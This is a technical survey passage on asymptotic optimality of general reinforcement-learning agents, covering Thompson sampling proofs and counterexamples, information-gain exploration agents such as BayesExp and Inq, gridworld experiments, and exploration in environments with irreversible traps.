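If the agent draws an overly optimistic environment, it follows the policy that is optimal there and discovers the error when it earns less than predicted. Drawing an overly pessimistic environment can leave the error undetected indefinitely, until the agent draws a better environment and earns more than the pessimistic one allows. Such draws keep occurring because the posterior weight of the true environment μ almost surely does not vanish.

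This reasoning is easy to turn into a proof for deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different argument.

### The proof

Their argument measures how much the remaining candidates disagree about the agent's own future. Let π be the agent's policy, and let D(ρ^π, ξ^π | h) be the total variation distance between the forecasts of ρ and of the mixture after history h. The average disagreement is

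F(h) = Σ_ρ w(ρ | h) · D(ρ^π, ξ^π | h)

**The disagreement vanishes.** Because of dominance, the expectation of F under μ^π is at most 1/w(μ) times its expectation under ξ^π. By Bayes' rule, the latter equals

Σ_ρ w(ρ) · E_ρ[ D(ρ^π, ξ^π | h) ]

where each expectation treats ρ as the true environment. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies to every ρ separately, so each expectation tends to zero. The weights sum to 1 and no distance exceeds 1, so the whole sum tends to zero. This holds for any policy, not just Thompson sampling.

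Each candidate's posterior weight is a martingale under the mixture, so it converges with probability one under ξ^π and, by dominance, under μ^π. Therefore, from some step onwards, a finite set of candidates that includes the true environment carries nearly all the weight, and each candidate in the set keeps at least some weight w_min > 0.

**Agreement extends to the sampled policies.** Let ρ be one of these candidates. Since its weight is at least w_min, its distance from the mixture is at most F/w_min. The same holds for μ, so the two forecasts of the agent's future differ by at most 2F/w_min. At each draw, the agent has probability at least w_min of following π*_ν for a full horizon, for every candidate ν in the set. The difference between the two forecasts of the agent's future is therefore at least w_min times the difference between ρ's and μ's forecasts under π*_ν. So their forecasts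 under π*_ν differ by at most 2F/w_min². If w_min = 0.01 and F is one in a million, this bound is 0.02.

**The value gap is small.** Let η = ε_t + 2F/w_min², where ε_t covers rewards beyond the horizon. The values of π*_μ and of π*_ρ then differ by at most η between the two environments, which gives

V*_μ ≤ V_ρ(π*_μ) + η ≤ V_ρ(π*_ρ) + η ≤ V_μ(π*_ρ) + 2η

The middle step holds because π*_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The policy the agent drew is therefore within 2η of optimal in the true environment. The expected gap at the time of each draw tends to zero as F and ε_t tend to zero.

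This argument needs no condition on the discount function, so it works even when the horizon grows in proportion to time, a case where no deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal.

### What can go wrong between draws

Leike and colleagues show that the agent is not strongly optimal, using the earlier example in which it keeps trying a path that never opens. To try the path, the agent takes an action α twice and forgoes the safe reward of 1/2 each time. After the first α, the best response is to turn back. But the agent continues, because it is committed to the environment it sampled, and in every environment where the first α is optimal, the second is too. With γ = 0.9, the agent's value after the first α is at least (0.9 − 0.81)/2 = 0.045 below optimal.

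This happens infinitely often with probability one, but the attempts become rarer after each failure, so the expected gap can still tend to zero.

The 2016 theorem states that the expected gap tends to zero over all steps, not just those at which the agent draws a candidate. For the steps between draws, the proof assumes that the agent follows each candidate's policy over the next horizon with probability at least w_min². But the agent's actions since the last draw may already have departed from that policy. In Wyeth and colleagues' step-by-step formula for the agent's action probabilities, a candidate whose policy would not have taken those actions has no influence until the next draw.

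A class of two environments shows that the theorem can fail at these steps. Let γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/t², so that a draw at step 1,000 lasts 132 steps. Each draw after step 1,000 starts a new round, and the agent first chooses left or right:

- **Right.** If the round starts at step t, the first reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + 10/t in μ and 1/2 − 10/t in ρ, and otherwise 0. Every later reward in the round is 1/2.
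- **Left.** Every reward is 1/2, but in the second half of the round the agent can press a button instead. Each press gives 1 in μ and 0 in ρ.

At the start of a round, the button is so far away that it adds at most 0.5/t to the value of going left in μ. Going right adds 0.1 · 10/t = 1/t. The optimal policy is therefore to go right in μ, and to go left without pressing the button in ρ, so neither policy tests the button. The first reward after going right gives some evidence about which environment is the true one, but the squared differences between μ and ρ have a finite sum, so the agent never rules out ρ. If it starts with equal weights, it will probably keep drawing ρ in about half of all rounds.

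In the second half of those rounds, the agent earns 1/2 per step when it could press the button and earn 1. The expected gap does not tend to zero at these steps, and its running average stays near 1/8. The gap does tend to zero at the steps where the agent draws a sample, as the proof requires, because discounting makes the button almost worthless from those steps.

This does not show that the agent fails in the class of all computable environments. That class also contains an environment that agrees with ρ about going right and with μ about the button. The optimal policy there is to go left and press, so an agent that sampled this environment would discover ρ's mistake. But the theorem covers every countable class, including the one with only μ and ρ. Later results on regret in recoverable environments and on play in games, which apply the theorem at every step, depend on the same part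 of its proof.

Under geometric discounting, the agent can avoid the problem by drawing a candidate every L steps, with L fixed. It has a positive chance of drawing the same candidate many times in a row, so the proof still covers horizons of any length. A gap that appears within L steps of a draw keeps at least γ^L of its weight when discounted back to the draw, so its expected size is at most 1/γ^L times the gap at the draw. This factor is about 103 for γ = 0.9 and L = 44. Because it is constant, the expected gap tends to zero at every step.

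### Is the agent weakly optimal?

Sources disagree on whether Thompson sampling has been proved weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 and again in 2020 that the 2016 paper had shown this, but that paper claims only optimality in mean and explicitly leaves weak optimality open, as does Leike's thesis. Neither property implies the other, and the 2016 proof that the later papers cite does not establish weak optimality. Hutter coauthored all three papers, so the most likely explanation is that the later two named the wrong notion. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, who include Hutter and Leike, again stated only optimality in mean.

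In the button example with ε_t = 1/t², the agent is not weakly optimal in the class of μ and ρ, because its average gap stays near 1/8. Weak optimality is therefore not guaranteed for countable classes in general, but the example does not settle whether it holds for the class of all computable environments.

With a fixed number of steps per draw and geometric discounting, the answer appears to be yes. The disagreement F tends to zero with probability one, not just on average, because each candidate either loses its weight or, by the merging theorem, comes to agree with the mixture, and the candidates outside a large enough finite set carry almost no weight. The gap at the draws therefore also tends to zero with probability one. Between draws, the expected gap given the history at the last draw tends to zero, and the strong law of large numbers for martingales then implies that the running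 average of the actual gaps does too.

If L = 1, the agent draws at every step, and the same reasoning gives strong optimality. This agrees with Leike, who expected such an agent to be strongly optimal under strong assumptions on the discount function, but considered it very inefficient in practice. Following each draw for longer makes deep exploration much more frequent, but also makes the agent persist with a plan that has turned out badly.

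### Why the posterior may not find the true environment

Suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 0.75 in both μ and another environment ν, while arm 2 gives 0.25 in μ and 0.5 in ν. The agent pulls arm 1 whichever environment it draws, so it acts optimally from the first step but its posterior never changes.

If arm 2 gave 1 in ν, the agent would eventually draw ν, pull arm 2 and refute ν. Thompson sampling tests a difference between environments only if it shows up under the optimal policy of a candidate the agent still considers possible. In the limit, each surviving candidate's optimal policy gives the same results in all the surviving candidates as in μ, so it doesn't matter which one the agent draws. The candidates may differ in every other respect. Leike and colleagues therefore describe the posterior as concentrating on environments that are indistinguishable from the true one,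 but generally not on the true one.

Leike and colleagues (2017) count this as an advantage for an agent whose only goal is reward, because it does not need to understand parts of the environment that it knows offer little reward. But the agent also misses information it could get at little loss of reward. If the 101-armed bandit had an extra lever that gave no reward but displayed the number of the best arm, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 would pull it first and get a value of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for arm 1. Thompson sampling would never pull it, because the optimal policy for a known bandit never uses the lever. The 2017 paper cites a similar result by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári for linear bandits, where the most efficient exploration includes actions that the agent can confidently judge to be suboptimal.

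*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) studies Markov decision processes that depend on an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values. It assumes that the data are informative about the parameter, in a sense based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that transition densities are uniformly positive, so no part of the state space can trap the agent. Under these stronger assumptions, the posterior weight of the true parameter tends to 1 with probability one. The value gap also tends to zero with probability one, and its expectation does so exponentially fast. The data are not informative in the bandit with the untested arm, because the arm the agent pulls provides no evidence about which of the two candidates is true.

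### How fast the agent learns

The convergence proof gives no rate, and Leike and colleagues think one is probably impossible without further assumptions, because the class of environments can be very large. Even with only two environments, the agent can wait a very long time. Suppose arm 1 gives 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 in the true environment but 0 in the other. If the true environment has prior weight 2^−20, the agent needs about a million draws on average before it first pulls arm 2, or about 46 million steps at 44 steps per draw. A smaller prior weight makes the wait proportionally longer.

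The sharpest regret rates are for Markov decision processes that restart after each episode, where the agent samples from its posterior once per episode. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that plain Thompson sampling achieves the best possible leading rate of regret with finitely many states and actions, even if the prior correlates all the rewards and transitions. Other recent work allows continuous states by modelling the environment with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over smooth functions. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) treats episodes of fixed length, and *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret for unbounded state spaces.

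Regret rates are also known for some environments with hidden state. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, study partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only signals of the underlying state. Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over the prior, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. In general it also grows exponentially with the length of an episode, and a matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. The growth becomes polynomial if there are no more hidden states than possible observations and the observations reveal enough about the state. These results still rely on restarts, which let the agent try again after a mistake.

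## Exploration driven by information gain

Thompson sampling learns about the environment only while seeking reward, so it never pulls a lever that only displays the number of the best arm. An agent that values information for its own sake would pull that lever. This idea led to Inq, the first agent proven to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments.

### A finite budget

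Let h be the history so far and h′ its continuation. The information gain from h′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior after h′ and the posterior before it:

IG(h′ | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | hh′) · log₂( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) )

The gain is zero if the posterior stays the same and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit.

For example, suppose a room has two covered lamps, each permanently on or off. Four environments are possible, and the agent considers them equally likely. Lifting one cover rules out two environments and raises the weight of each of the others from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. Lifting the other cover brings a second bit. The agent is then certain which environment it is in, and no action can bring further gain. The total gain of 2 bits equals the entropy of the prior.

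The entropy of a distribution, Ent(w) = −Σ_ν w(ν) log₂ w(ν), measures its uncertainty. At each step, the expected information gain equals the expected fall in entropy, because under the mixture each environment's expected next weight is its current weight. Over many steps, these expected falls add up to the prior's entropy minus the expected final entropy. Since entropy cannot be negative, the expected total gain never exceeds Ent(w), whatever the agent does and however long it runs. If the agent could only see the first lamp through a blurred window that shows its state correctly three times out of four, one look would provide about 0.19 bits. Repeated looks would bring the expected total closer to 1 bit but never past it.

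Information gain equals the reduction in entropy only in expectation. A single surprising percept can raise the entropy. For example, if a percept moves the agent from 90% confidence in one of two environments to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but the information gain is 0.74 bits.

These expectations are calculated under the agent's beliefs. In the true environment μ, dominance limits the expected total to Ent(w)/w(μ), which can be much larger. For example, if μ has prior weight 2^−20 and one other environment has the rest, the prior's entropy is only 0.00002 bits, but discovering that μ is the true environment yields 20 bits, and the bound is 21.4 bits.

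The prior's entropy can also be infinite. If the n-th environment has weight proportional to 1/(n (log n)²) for n ≥ 2, the weights have a finite sum but infinite entropy. AIXI's weights 2^{−K(ν)} also have infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using weights proportional to 2^{−(1+ε)K(ν)} for some ε > 0, which decrease slightly faster with complexity but are still positive for every computable environment.

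### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward, so it needs no teacher to set its tasks. One version, the Shannon agent, values a percept by its surprise, −log₂ ξ(e | h, a). Another, the Square agent, values it by −ξ(e | h, a). Both look for percepts they cannot predict. This is a good strategy in deterministic environments, where a percept is unpredictable only if the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

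In stochastic environments, noise is unpredictable too. Suppose the room with the lamps also has a screen that shows one of 256 patterns at random at each step. Watching the screen gives 8 bits of surprise per step, while lifting a cover gives at most 1 bit. The Shannon agent therefore watches the screen forever and never looks at the lamps.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, avoid this by making information gain the agent's reward. The expected gain from following a policy π for the next m steps is

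G(π | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · KL( ν^π ‖ ξ^π )

where KL compares the two forecasts of those m steps. The gain is large if the candidate environments disagree with their own average about what π will produce. All four candidates give the screen the same probabilities, so watching it brings no gain. This agent lifts both covers.

Leike shows that seeking surprise can also fail in environments that may end. In his example, action α leads with probability 0.1 to a percept that identifies which of two environments is the true one, and otherwise ends the interaction. Action β leads to the same percept in both environments, with probability 0.5. The entropy formula gives 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β, from which it can learn nothing.

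Other measures of how far the posterior moves can also mislead an agent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares two ways of learning about four random bits. An agent can see all four at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the posterior weights, it earns 1.875 for seeing all four together and 1 for each bit it sees separately, or 3 in total, so it prefers to learn less. Information gain does not depend on how the evidence is divided up, so an agent rewarded for it would earn 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second.

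### Learning about actions not taken

An information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. In a simple version of the argument, the agent repeatedly picks the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain and carries it out before picking another. The total expected gain is finite, so with probability one the expected gains along the agent's history have a finite sum and tend to zero. No other m-step plan has a higher expected gain when the agent chooses, so the expected gain from every other plan also tends to zero.

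The true environment μ is one term in the formula for G, so for every plan π

KL( μ^π ‖ ξ^π ) ≤ G(π | h) / w(μ | h)

The posterior weight of μ almost surely stays above some positive number, so the agent's forecast becomes accurate for every plan. If the weight is 0.1 and the most informative plan has an expected gain of 0.0002 bits, the agent's probability for any event in the next m steps is off by less than 0.03 under any plan. A reward-seeking Bayesian agent has such a guarantee only for its own policy.

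The guarantee covers only what can still happen. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with two unknown bits. The first action reveals one of them, and every later observation is 0. The agent never learns the other bit, but its forecasts are perfect from then on because that bit no longer affects anything.

They also show that policies with the same expected total gain can differ in how long they leave the agent badly wrong. In their main example, an alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, or permanently give up that chance. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings and has an entropy of 2 bits, all of which every policy gains in expectation. An agent that skips the inspection still hears the alarm if it rings, and otherwise becomes more and more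 confident that it won't. After ten silent checks, it gives a later alarm a probability of 1 in 1,025. But no finite silence rules out a later alarm, so at any given time there are possible worlds in which this agent is still badly wrong.

An agent that maximizes the undiscounted total is therefore indifferent to whether it inspects the machine. With any discount factor below 1, it inspects the machine because earlier information counts for more. If skipping the inspection also turns on a display of random colours, the Shannon and Square agents skip it at every discount factor. Viteri and colleagues prove that every real improvement in exploration raises the undiscounted total if the class is finite and the prior gives each environment positive weight.

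### BayesExp

A pure knowledge-seeker ignores reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines it with a Bayes-optimal agent. As Leike describes it, the agent has a threshold ε_t that falls towards zero, and at each decision point t it does the following:

1. It calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy offers over the next ε_t-effective horizon, H_t.
2. If this gain exceeds ε_t, it follows the information-seeking policy for H_t steps.
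3. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action for one step and checks again.

In the room with the lamps, BayesExp lifts both covers and then pursues reward forever. In a class that contains infinitely many environments, the expected information gain may keep exceeding the threshold even as both shrink, so BayesExp may never stop exploring in bursts.

The finite budget of information gain limits the time the agent spends on exploration bursts. Each burst starts with an expected gain above ε_t, and with probability one these expected gains have a finite sum C. There are therefore at most C/ε_t bursts up to step t, and they last at most C·H_t/ε_t steps in total if the horizon H_t does not shrink. The fraction of time spent on bursts tends to zero if H_t/ε_t grows more slowly than t.

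For example, with γ = 0.9, ε_t = 1/√t and C = 2, the first million steps contain at most 2,000 bursts of up to 66 steps each, which limits exploration to 13% of the time. By step 10^12, the limit is below 0.03%.

When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy offers much information, so the agent predicts the near future accurately under every policy. Its value estimates are therefore nearly right for the Bayes-optimal policy and the policy that is optimal in μ. The agent estimates that the Bayes-optimal policy is at least as good as the other, so the Bayes-optimal policy must be nearly optimal in μ. The agent's value can still be low shortly before a burst of exploration, because it includes the reward the agent will lose during the burst. If the horizon is bounded, the strong law of large numbers for martingales shows that such steps also make up a vanishing share of all steps. The running average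 of the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value in μ therefore tends to zero, which is weak asymptotic optimality.

If the horizon grows more slowly than t for every fixed ε, the threshold can fall slowly enough to satisfy the condition. With the discount γ_t = e^{−√t}/√t, for example, the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 9,200 steps at step one million. With γ_t = 1/t², a burst with the same ε would last 99 times as long as the agent has already run, so the argument fails. BayesExp is deterministic, so the theorem on deterministic policies rules out strong optimality in the class of all computable environments.

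BayesExp requires optimal policies, which in general are not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that policies within ε of the maximum information gain are limit-computable for finite horizons. They also construct a weakly optimal, limit-computable agent based on BayesExp. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, prove that a carefully designed combination of Bayesian reinforcement learning and exploration achieves the best possible worst-case bound on the number of seriously suboptimal steps in a very general class of environments. It also does better when the environment is easier.

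### Inq

BayesExp commits itself to each burst, so its value drops whenever one begins. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, never commits itself. Cohen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, call an m-step plan with the largest expected information gain an expedition. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length m, both those that would start now and those that would have started k steps ago, for every k below m. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

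ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · G_m }

where G_m is the expected gain from the whole expedition when it started, and η is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term in the formula caps the exploration probability. An expedition of length m has m possible starting times, so the caps for that length add up to 1/(m(m+1)), and the caps for all lengths add up to 1. To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it again at each of its m steps, so long expeditions are extremely rare, even at the highest rate.

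| Length of the expedition | Highest probability of taking its next action | Probability of completing it at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | about 4 · 10^−31 |
| 44 | 1/87,120 | about 4 · 10^−218 |

Inq has to consider expeditions that started in the past, because otherwise it could never carry out one from beginning to end.

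Unlike a fixed schedule, this rule responds to rare opportunities, such as the feature described earlier that an agent can see only by exploring at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose η = 1 and Inq initially assigns probability 1/2 to the feature existing. At each of these steps, exploring would provide 1 bit of information, so Inq explores with probability at least 1/2, however late the step. It misses ten opportunities in a row with probability at most 1/1,024. The probability of exploring also depends on expected information gain in Mentee, a later agent that leaves exploratory actions to a mentor.

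### From finite information to strong optimality

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal for every countable class that contains the true environment, provided the prior has finite entropy and the effective horizon is bounded.

**Exploration fades.** Fix a length m, and let ρ_t be the probability that Inq takes the first action of an m-step expedition that starts at step t. Inq carries out the whole expedition with probability at least ρ_t^m. Since information gain is never negative, the expected gain of Inq's own policy over those m steps is at least ρ_t^m · G_m. By the definition of ρ_t, G_m is at least ρ_t/η, so this expected gain is at least ρ_t^{m+1}/η.

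Now take every m-th step, so that the expeditions don't overlap. Their gains all come out of the same budget, so the values of ρ_t^{m+1} at these steps have an expected sum of at most η · Ent(w). There are m ways to choose the starting point, and moving from the mixture to the true environment costs a factor 1/w(μ). In the true environment, the sum of ρ_t^{m+1} over all steps therefore has an expectation of at most

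m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ)

Because this is finite, ρ_t tends to zero with probability one, and therefore so does the exploration probability for each length. The caps for all lengths from 100 upwards add up to 1/100, and those from 1,000 upwards to 1/1,000, so the total exploration probability also tends to zero.

**Predictions become accurate.** The cap for each length is fixed, so ρ_t can tend to zero only if G_m does. Eventually no m-step plan is informative, and the inequality for information-seeking agents then implies that Inq's forecasts become accurate for all m-step plans.

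With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, only the next 44 steps matter. Once the forecasts for all 44-step plans are accurate, the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true environment. If the total exploration probability stays below 0.0001 at each step, Inq follows that policy for all 44 steps with probability above 99.5%. The same reasoning works for every tolerance, so the gap between Inq's value and the optimal value tends to zero with probability one.

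The proof gives only a loose bound on how long exploration takes. In the room with the lamps, with η = 1, the bound on the sum for three-step expeditions is 3 · 2/(1/4) = 24. Each step at the highest rate adds only (1/36)^4 to the sum, so the bound allows 40 million such steps on average, though Inq would probably lift both covers within a few dozen. For 44-step expeditions, the bound exceeds 10^220 steps.

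Inq is consistent with the theorem on deterministic policies because it decides at random, at every step, whether to continue an expedition. In the environments where an unbroken run of down may unlock a reward after step k, Inq has to find the reward with probability one for every k. Until it does, its history is the same as in the environment without the reward. So it completes infinitely many runs with probability one even in the environment without the reward.

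The last part of the proof fails without a bounded horizon. Inq's forecasts become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but the horizon may grow faster than the agent learns about the more distant future. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that with an unbounded horizon, no agent can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

### Information that matters for reward

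Inq and BayesExp may spend time learning facts that are irrelevant to reward. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike describes a bandit with three equally noisy arms whose average rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Each pull is equally informative about its own arm, so an agent that maximizes information gain keeps pulling the third arm at a constant rate, long after it is clearly the worst. The number of such pulls needed to find the best arm grows only logarithmically.

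Exploration potential counts only uncertainty about the value of policies that might be optimal:

EP(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · | V*_ν(h) − V_ξ(π*_ν | h) |

For each candidate ν, it compares the value of ν's optimal policy in ν with the agent's current estimate of that policy's value.

Suppose arm 1 always gives 0.75, and arm 2 gives either 0.25 or 0.5, with equal probability. Pulling arm 2 would give the agent 1 bit of information, but the exploration potential is zero, because arm 1 is best in both cases and the agent knows its value. If arm 2 instead gave either 0.25 or 1, the agent would estimate its value at 0.625. Arm 2 is best only if it gives 1, which is 0.375 above the estimate, so the exploration potential is 1/2 · 0.375 ≈ 0.19.

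An agent becomes asymptotically optimal if its exploration potential tends to zero while it gradually shifts to the policy that looks best. The converse needs an extra condition: no policy can approach the optimal value in the long run while continuing to act differently from the optimal policy.

Leike tested an agent that always takes the action expected to leave the lowest exploration potential. In a four-armed bandit with reward probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, it overtook UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, after 10,000 steps but did not beat Thompson sampling. Leike notes that minimizing exploration potential is generally not a good way to collect reward in more complex environments, such as Markov decision processes.

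### Experiments in gridworlds

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017) tested several of these agents with AIXIjs, their open-source software. Their main environment was a maze of 10 by 10 tiles, in which the agent could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. An ordinary step carried a penalty of 1, and hitting a wall a penalty of 10. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and averaged the results over 50 runs.

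Each agent used one of two models. In the first, the agent knew the maze and only had to find the dispenser. In the second, it also had to learn the layout, treating each tile separately.

The knowledge-seeking agents behaved largely as the theory predicts. Aslanides reports that the Shannon and Square agents got stuck on a tile that produced random percepts, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In the ordinary maze, the dispenser acted as a source of noise. With the first model, an agent that found the dispenser had nothing left to learn. The Shannon and Square agents then stayed there because its rewards were random, while the information-seeking agent wandered at random, which gave it a slightly better exploration score. Its lead was much larger with the second model. In one run, it passed the dispenser early and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440.

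The Bayes-optimal agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either model. It still collected more reward than Thompson sampling, which has the stronger asymptotic guarantee. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50.

The main reason is the planning method. The agents could not calculate optimal policies, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating possible futures. They simulated 600 futures per decision and looked only six steps ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, six steps carry about 6% of the discount weight, while the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is 459 steps. If a Thompson sampling agent draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than six steps away, its search finds no reward. Even when it can reach the sampled location, it waits there until the next draw. The Bayes-optimal agent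 keeps moving because each empty tile makes the dispenser more likely to be in one of the unvisited tiles. With a horizon of ten steps and equal computing time per action, the difference between the agents was smaller, since planning in one sampled environment takes less computation than planning in the whole mixture.

The approximation also produced results that the theory doesn't explain. The Bayes-optimal agent did worse with a dispenser that always gave a reward than with one that gave a reward 75% of the time. Aslanides and colleagues attribute this to the agent's posterior ruling out environments so quickly that planning became difficult. In one test, the Shannon and Square agents collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this. The planner requires a known range of possible rewards, but surprise has no upper limit, so the Shannon agent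 used an arbitrary one.

Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp but report no runs with it. Cohen and colleagues later compared BayesExp with Inq and Thompson sampling in the same software, again with 50 runs, 600 simulated futures and a six-step planning horizon. All three performed similarly in 10-by-10-tile mazes. In 20-by-20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp performed about equally well and beat Thompson sampling, which more often sampled environments where the dispenser was out of its planner's reach.

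The tests show that exploration based on information gain can work with a crude planner, but they don't test Inq's advantage over BayesExp. Inq could only consider expeditions of up to six steps, although its proof relies on expeditions of every length. An agent in these mazes can also return to any tile it has left. As Cohen and colleagues point out, good exploration in a gridworld just means visiting new places, and both agents do that.

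## Exploration in environments with traps

If some tiles in those mazes were traps, the agent could lose all its future reward by visiting new places. A trap permanently lowers the value the agent can reach. The agent may eventually enter one if it explores forever, but without exploring it may never find the best policy.

### Two doors

Leike gives a minimal example, which goes back to Hutter's 2005 book. An agent's first step is to choose between two doors. In environment μ₁, the left door leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and the right door leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In μ₂, the doors are swapped. The agent can never leave heaven or hell once it enters, and it has no information about which environment it is in.

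After m steps, an agent that chose the left door has a regret of 0 in μ₁ and m in μ₂. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. Every policy has an expected regret of at least m/2 in one of the two environments, so no policy has sublinear regret in both. Better exploration can't help, because the only informative action is also irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

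Yet all actions bring the same reward from step 2 onwards, so every policy is asymptotically optimal in this class, as was the agent that broke the slot machine. Plaut and colleagues consider asymptotic optimality unsuitable for high-stakes uses, since a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. But no agent facing the two doors could meet a stricter standard that compared it with the best policy from the first step.

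### Recoverable environments

Sublinear regret becomes possible if the agent can make up for its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment μ recoverable if

sup_π | E_μ^{π*}[V*_μ(h_{<t})] − E_μ^π[V*_μ(h_{<t})] | → 0 as t → ∞

The first term is the average optimal value after the agent has followed the optimal policy π* up to step t. The second is the same average after it has followed some other policy π, possibly the worst one. The agent must therefore lose less and less value by switching to the optimal policy late as t grows. In the two-door example, the difference stays at 1.

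Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discount function. Suppose the agent can repair any mistake, but must go 100 steps without reward before it again earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, its value just after a mistake is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, however late the mistake happens, so the environment is not recoverable. With γ_t = e^{−√t}/√t, the horizon grows, and 100 steps account for about 5% of the remaining weight at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million. The value lost to a mistake therefore tends to zero. Leike and colleagues note that, for growing horizons, every finite-state environment is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't observe the state directly.

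A policy provably has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount function meets three conditions: every weight is positive, the weights never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the time step t.

The proof compares the agent with a policy that collects the most reward over the first m steps. Because the environment is recoverable, both eventually reach histories with almost the same optimal value on average, and the agent collects nearly all of that value. From some step t₀ onwards, its expected discounted reward is therefore less than ε below the other policy's. A lemma converts this into a bound on undiscounted regret:

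regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_m(ε)

Here H_m(ε) is the ε-effective horizon at step m. With the discount γ_t = e^{−√t}/√t, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 1,000, the bound at step one million is about 20,400, or 2% of the steps. For any ε, the bound divided by m eventually falls to about ε, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

Without the conditions on discounting, the theorem can fail. If some steps have no weight, the agent may miss all the reward available at those steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to time, the agent may keep exploring for a fixed share of its time.

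Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then 0 forever, while another gives 0.6 forever. With γ = 0.9, their normalized discounted values are 0.65 and 0.6, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first action and collects a total reward of 10. The second action would have given more than that by step 17, and from then on the regret grows by 0.6 per step.

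Leike and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments. That conclusion requires the expected gap to vanish at every step, so the problem with the steps between draws affects it too.

### Trying everything

Many real environments are not recoverable. Cohen and colleagues (2020) study what happens to an asymptotically optimal agent in such an environment. They assume that the true environment μ contains no heaven, meaning that, with probability one, the agent's value in μ does not come arbitrarily close to 1. This No Heaven assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the agent gets 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth, its value never exceeds 0.95.

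The main tool is the Try Everything lemma. A context is a set of finite histories that a program can recognize, such as those in which a robot has just reached the top of a staircase. The lemma states that if a context occurs infinitely often, then for any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, follow that policy for m steps from that context infinitely often. If the robot is such an agent and keeps reaching the top of the stairs, it will repeatedly drive forward from there for three time steps.

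To prove this, suppose the robot has completed exactly four such drives. Cohen and colleagues construct an environment ν that matches μ until the robot completes a fifth drive, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. ν is computable because μ, the context and the policy are. A strongly optimal agent must therefore also succeed in ν.

A moment is critical if one more step forward would complete the fifth drive. At a critical moment, the optimal value in ν is 1. If critical moments occurred infinitely often, the robot would never take that step, because no critical moments could follow it. Its history would then be equally likely in μ and ν, and by the No Heaven assumption its value in μ would stay some distance below 1.

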